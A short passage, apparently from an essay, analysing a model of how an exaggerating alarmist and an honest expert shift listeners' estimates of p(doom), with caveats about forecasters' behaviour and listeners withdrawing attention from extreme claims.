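In this model, an exaggerator who never changes position gains influence over people who listen in good faith. An alarmist who privately put the risk at 50% could nearly double both listeners' final estimates by saying 90%. An honest expert who changes her mind when she hears a good argument has less effect on the group's final estimates.

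The forecasters in the institute's debates behaved as if λ were close to zero, so the first two rows probably exaggerate the effect on experts. They may be more accurate for people who have just heard of p(doom). The model also assumes that listeners keep giving a speaker the same weight however extreme the claim is. The last row drops that assumption. If the alarmist's 90% makes Ann and Ben stop listening to him and turn to the sceptic, both end up less worried than if he had said 50% and kept their attention.
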